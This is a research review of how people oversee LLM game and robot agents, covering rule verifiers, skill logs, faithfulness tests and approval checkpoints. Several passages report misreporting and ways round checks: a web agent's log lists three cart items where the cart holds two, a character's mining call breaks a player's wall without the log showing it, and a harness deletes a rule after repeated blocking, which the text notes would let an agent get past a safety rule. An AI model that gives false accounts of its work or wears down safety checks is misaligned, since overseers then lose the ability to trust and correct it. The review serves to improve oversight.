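Gokhale and colleagues offer a proof that an episode with $N$ states can yield at most $N$ distinct rules if every state must keep at least one permitted action. This bound would limit how many rules a person has to review. However, the proof counts only one condition per state, but several can be true at once, such as "has a log" and "has a log but no planks".

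### One rule in a Minecraft episode

One of the critic's rules concerns mining stone. Let $w$, $s$ and $i$ mean that the character is holding a wooden, stone or iron pickaxe, and let $m$ be the action of mining stone:

$$G\big((\neg w \wedge \neg s \wedge \neg i) \Rightarrow X(\neg m)\big).$$

If the character isn't holding a pickaxe, its next action must not be mining stone, even if it has just made a wooden pickaxe.

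| Proposed action | Pickaxe in hand? | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| `mineBlock("stone")` | No | Blocks the call and returns the rule |
| `equipItem("wooden_pickaxe")` | No | Allows it, because the rule concerns only mining stone |
| `mineBlock("stone")` | Yes | Allows it, and the character walks to a block and digs it out |

The mistake costs an extra model call but no action in the game.

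Only eight of the 20 rules printed for the main Minecraft agent forbid something in this way. The other 12 require a specific action, such as crafting planks if the agent has logs but no planks. Together, these 12 rules cover most of the steps for mining a diamond. LogicGuard therefore does some of the actor's planning as well as supervising the actor.

### Household tasks and diamonds

Gokhale and colleagues first tested LogicGuard on 100 simulated household tasks from the Behavior benchmark, with a limit of 40 actions per attempt. The actor used InnerMonologue, a method in which the model writes down its reasoning and receives feedback after each action. The actor completed 47 tasks alone and 72 with LogicGuard. The critic worked on the failed tasks for up to two rounds, which gave the actor further attempts at them. Gokhale and colleagues don't report how many of the 53 failures a retry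 alone would have fixed, so the rules may not account for the whole gain.

In Minecraft, they ran each method five times.

| Agent | Runs that reached a diamond | Average calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| InnerMonologue | 4 of 5 | 45.5 |
| InnerMonologue with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 35.8 |
| SayCan | 0 of 5 | not applicable |
| SayCan with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 45.4 |

SayCan, the kitchen robot's method, had 19 handwritten rules about which actions were possible, but it kept choosing to explore and never made a wooden tool. The critic's rules blocked exploration until the agent had the right tools.

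With InnerMonologue, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the verifier blocked 15% of actions as unsafe. Gokhale and colleagues give no action counts, but at about 36 calls per run, 4.5% would be roughly eight failures across five runs. They attribute the remaining failures to errors in path planning, which happens at a lower level than the rules cover.

"Unsafe" has a narrow meaning here. The printed rules cover mistakes like crafting without ingredients or mining with the wrong tool. None concerns lava, the character's health or other players' property. The results are good evidence that rules can prevent wasted actions, but the experiments didn't test whether rules prevent harm.

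LogicGuard would also need changes before it could enforce real prohibitions. If the same rule blocks the actor too many times, the harness deletes the rule so that the agent can try something else. This helps when the critic has written a bad rule, but it would let an agent get past a safety rule by repeatedly proposing the forbidden action.

### Safe plans and unsafe movements

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used temporal logic to check household agents before and after their plans became movements. The table shows the share that broke no safety rule.

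| Model | Safe plans | Safe executions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% |

The columns come from different simulators and tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much danger arises during execution. The individual failures are more informative. In one, a lit candle ended up close to paper. A plan to put a candle on a table can be safe or dangerous depending on exactly where the candle goes, which the plan doesn't specify.

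Zhan and colleagues also compared their formal checks with a language model that judged the executions. The judge recognised 95% of the safe executions but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. Feedback from the formal checks raised Claude Opus 4.7's share of safe executions by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points for feedback from the judge.

A verifier enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one, so safety still depends on writing the rules correctly. When models translated safety requirements from English into temporal logic, GPT-5.5 matched the reference meaning 71% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 matched it 82% of the time.

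### A wall in the way

Suppose an agent calls `mineBlock("stone")` and the nearest stone is behind another player's house. *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, a route-planning plug-in for Mineflayer, lets the character break blocks in its way by default. Going around the house would take 20 extra steps, so the pathfinder sends the character through the wall. The character breaks two oak planks, walks through the gap and digs out the stone.

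| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Skill log | `mineBlock("stone")` succeeded and produced one cobblestone | The route and the wall |
| Code of the skill and pathfinder | The character may break most blocks on its route, though not chests | Whether it broke any this time |
| Primitive log | The character broke two oak planks, then one stone, at these coordinates | Who owned the planks and whether the model knew about the wall |

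A skill log that also recorded the inventory might contain a clue. The character would probably pick up the two planks as it walked through the gap, and a call to mine stone has no obvious reason to produce wood. But a supervisor would have to notice the wood and then check the primitive log to find out where it came from.

LogicGuard would allow the call because the character is holding a pickaxe and none of the 30 statements about the state refers to walls or ownership. The pathfinder's settings are a better place to protect walls. A programmer can set `canDig` to false, although this also prevents the pathfinder from tunnelling to buried ore. A more precise option is to define an area where the pathfinder may not break blocks, but someone still has to give the harness the locations of the houses. `mineBlock` also needs its own check in case its target block is part of a wall.

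### Reading different kinds of skill

A supervisor can inspect the most in advance when skills are written as readable code. The inspection may have to extend beyond the skill's own code, as in the wall example, where the relevant line is a default setting in a plug-in that the skill calls.

With a text skill, the log can show that the model read a piece of advice, but not how the advice affected it. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares records of coding agents working with and without a skill. One skill ended with a step to commit and document the work. The agent stopped there, but without the skill it went on to do the validation the task required. The skill's text didn't tell the agent to skip validation. This single case doesn't show how common such effects are.

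A supervisor can also change an agent's stored advice to test whether the agent depends on it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes versions of this test in which researchers blank out the advice, scramble it or replace it with something irrelevant. If the agent still behaves the same way, reading its library would reveal little about its behaviour.

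A supervisor can easily check actions aimed at a screen position, such as those in OpenHA, by marking the coordinates on the screenshot and seeing whether the target is a tree or part of a house. But the supervisor still doesn't know what path the low-level controller will take to the target.

Learned codes are the hardest to read. The supervisor would need recordings of what the agent did after each of thousands of codes, and the same code may lead to different movements in different scenes. But *Coarse-to-Control* (2026) argues that plans written in such codes preserve details of space and timing that language leaves out.

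### A readable name is not a true account

The supervisor can't learn about the wall from the name `mineBlock`, readable as it is. *SkillConsist* (2026) examines this problem in skill packages for software agents by comparing what each skill declares with what its contents do. The test set contains 633 skills and 442 marked inconsistencies, including declared behavior that is missing and actual behavior that is undeclared.

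Not every inconsistency causes trouble. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports 1,182 confirmed inconsistencies in 575 skills and tests their effects with three models on 49 tasks. The models responded differently to the inconsistencies they encountered, so the same faulty description could matter more for one model than another.

Even in LogicGuard, a rule's explanation can differ from its formula. One explanation says that an agent should equip its iron pickaxe if it owns one and isn't holding it. The formula adds the condition that the agent has fewer than two sticks. An agent with two sticks and an unequipped iron pickaxe would meet the explanation's conditions but not the formula's, so a supervisor who read only the explanation would misunderstand the rule.

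A log would be more reliable if it recorded intended and actual outcomes separately. In *MotorMind* (2026), a robot system, the model proposes an action and predicts its result, and the controller then records what the robot did. For the stone example, the log could show the expected change (one stone block removed) beside the actual change (one stone block and two planks removed).

### Does the stated action control the key presses?

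OpenHA's stated high-level actions may not give a supervisor reliable advance notice, because the model also receives the screen as input when it chooses a key press and could choose one that doesn't fit the action it has just written.

In the earlier example of the oak and the birch, researchers could let the agent write "attack the oak", then replace this with "attack the birch" and leave the picture and instruction unchanged. If the statement controls the key press, the probability of turning left should fall from 0.9 to 0.1. If the statement has no effect, the probability should stay near the overall figure of 0.74 whichever tree the statement names.

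In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) define a similar test for driving models. If the stated action is changed from keeping the lane to turning right, the planned path should turn right too. They distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. In 200 driving samples, they found that further training often improved the planned path even when the stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

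Foutter and colleagues considered the replacement test impractical for training, so they instead trained a model to produce reasoning that agrees with the scene and the action. They point out that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can choose its action some other way and still write a matching explanation.

No published study appears to have run the replacement test on OpenHA or CrossAgent. The closest result comes from *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested a robot system with a planner and a separate controller. The planner writes a series of target positions, and the controller turns each into movements. The controller also receives the camera images and the instruction. Xie and colleagues replaced every target position with the robot's current position, which removed the planned destination, and ran 500 simulated episodes per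 system.

| How the controller receives the target | Success with the full plan | Success lost without the targets |
|---|---|---|
| As an extra input | 91.0% | 0 points |
| In every layer, without safeguards | 15% | 14 points |
| In every layer, with safeguards | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The robot did equally well with or without the target as an extra input. Erasing the target changed the robot's movements only 0.6% as much as redrawing the controller's random noise did, whereas swapping the main camera image changed them 2.81 times as much as redrawing the noise. A supervisor could therefore have read a sensible plan and corrected a target position with almost no effect on the robot.

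Without safeguards, sending the target to every layer made the controller rely on it too heavily and make little use of the images. The successful version added noise to the targets during training and sometimes removed them, so the controller had to use both the targets and the images. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, and their targets are positions rather than named skills. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can succeed often while ignoring its stated plan.

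Other robot models do respond to words. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes how changing the object named in an instruction can redirect a robot's reach. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that models differ in how sensitive they are to changes in language. These experiments change the instruction rather than a plan the model wrote, but they are a reason to test each agent separately.

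### Can people find errors in a log?

No published study appears to measure how well people predict a game agent's behaviour from its skill log. The nearest evidence comes from three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026).

One participant wanted food added to an online cart. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The agent had guessed the child's ticket price in six of them, and only three participants noticed.

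Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested different summaries of the agent's work. People identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and this could easily happen with a skill log, where "equip pickaxe, mine stone, craft furnace" looks reasonable even if the character went through a wall.

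In the last study, an improved interface helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

Software can help by selecting what a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight language models as monitors of coding agents. One task was to find changes in a program's behaviour that its existing tests did not catch. The wall is similar because a check for cobblestone in the inventory would pass. Grouping related evidence and linking it to the original records improved the monitors' results in most settings, but they still missed many important decisions.

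### Approval, interruption and review

A supervisor can step in before a skill runs, while it runs, or before it enters the library.

Approval works best when the supervisor sees the likely consequences as well as the skill's name. Someone shown only `mineBlock("stone")` will probably approve it. The pathfinder can calculate a route before the character moves, so a harness could check the route for protected blocks and ask for approval only if it finds any. The supervisor would then make far fewer decisions than if every call needed approval. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' browser agent asks for approval before irreversible actions, though some participants wanted to suggest an alternative rather than only accept or reject the request.

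Interrupting a skill can catch changes that happen after approval. CodeHack's handlers stop a skill when the character loses health, and a similar handler could stop the pathfinder before it breaks a protected block. The handler would have to check before the pathfinder digs, because one that runs after a plank breaks can protect only the remaining blocks.

The pathfinder's normal stop command waits until the character reaches the next point on its route, so that the character doesn't stop in mid-air. A separate command stops the character immediately. A supervisor needs both, because whether it is safer to finish the current movement may depend on the situation.

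New skills need a review before an agent stores them, because every later call can repeat a mistake. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as only partly verifiable before use. It compares systems whose checks range from unit tests to a language model's judgement to no check at all. The survey lists Voyager's check as a unit test, although GPT-4 judges the result and looks only at the character's final state. For a mining skill, a better test would put a house between the character and the stone, then compare every block before and after the run. Review also matters because someone may tamper with a skill file, and *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) warns against relying on a skill's own description.

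A skill's approval can also become outdated after the skill is stored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that almost no system rechecks a stored procedure when an agent reuses it. A mining skill that passed review in an empty world could become destructive once other players have built houses there, even though its code hasn't changed. The harness could repeat the test in a copy of the current world before allowing the skill to run near the new buildings.
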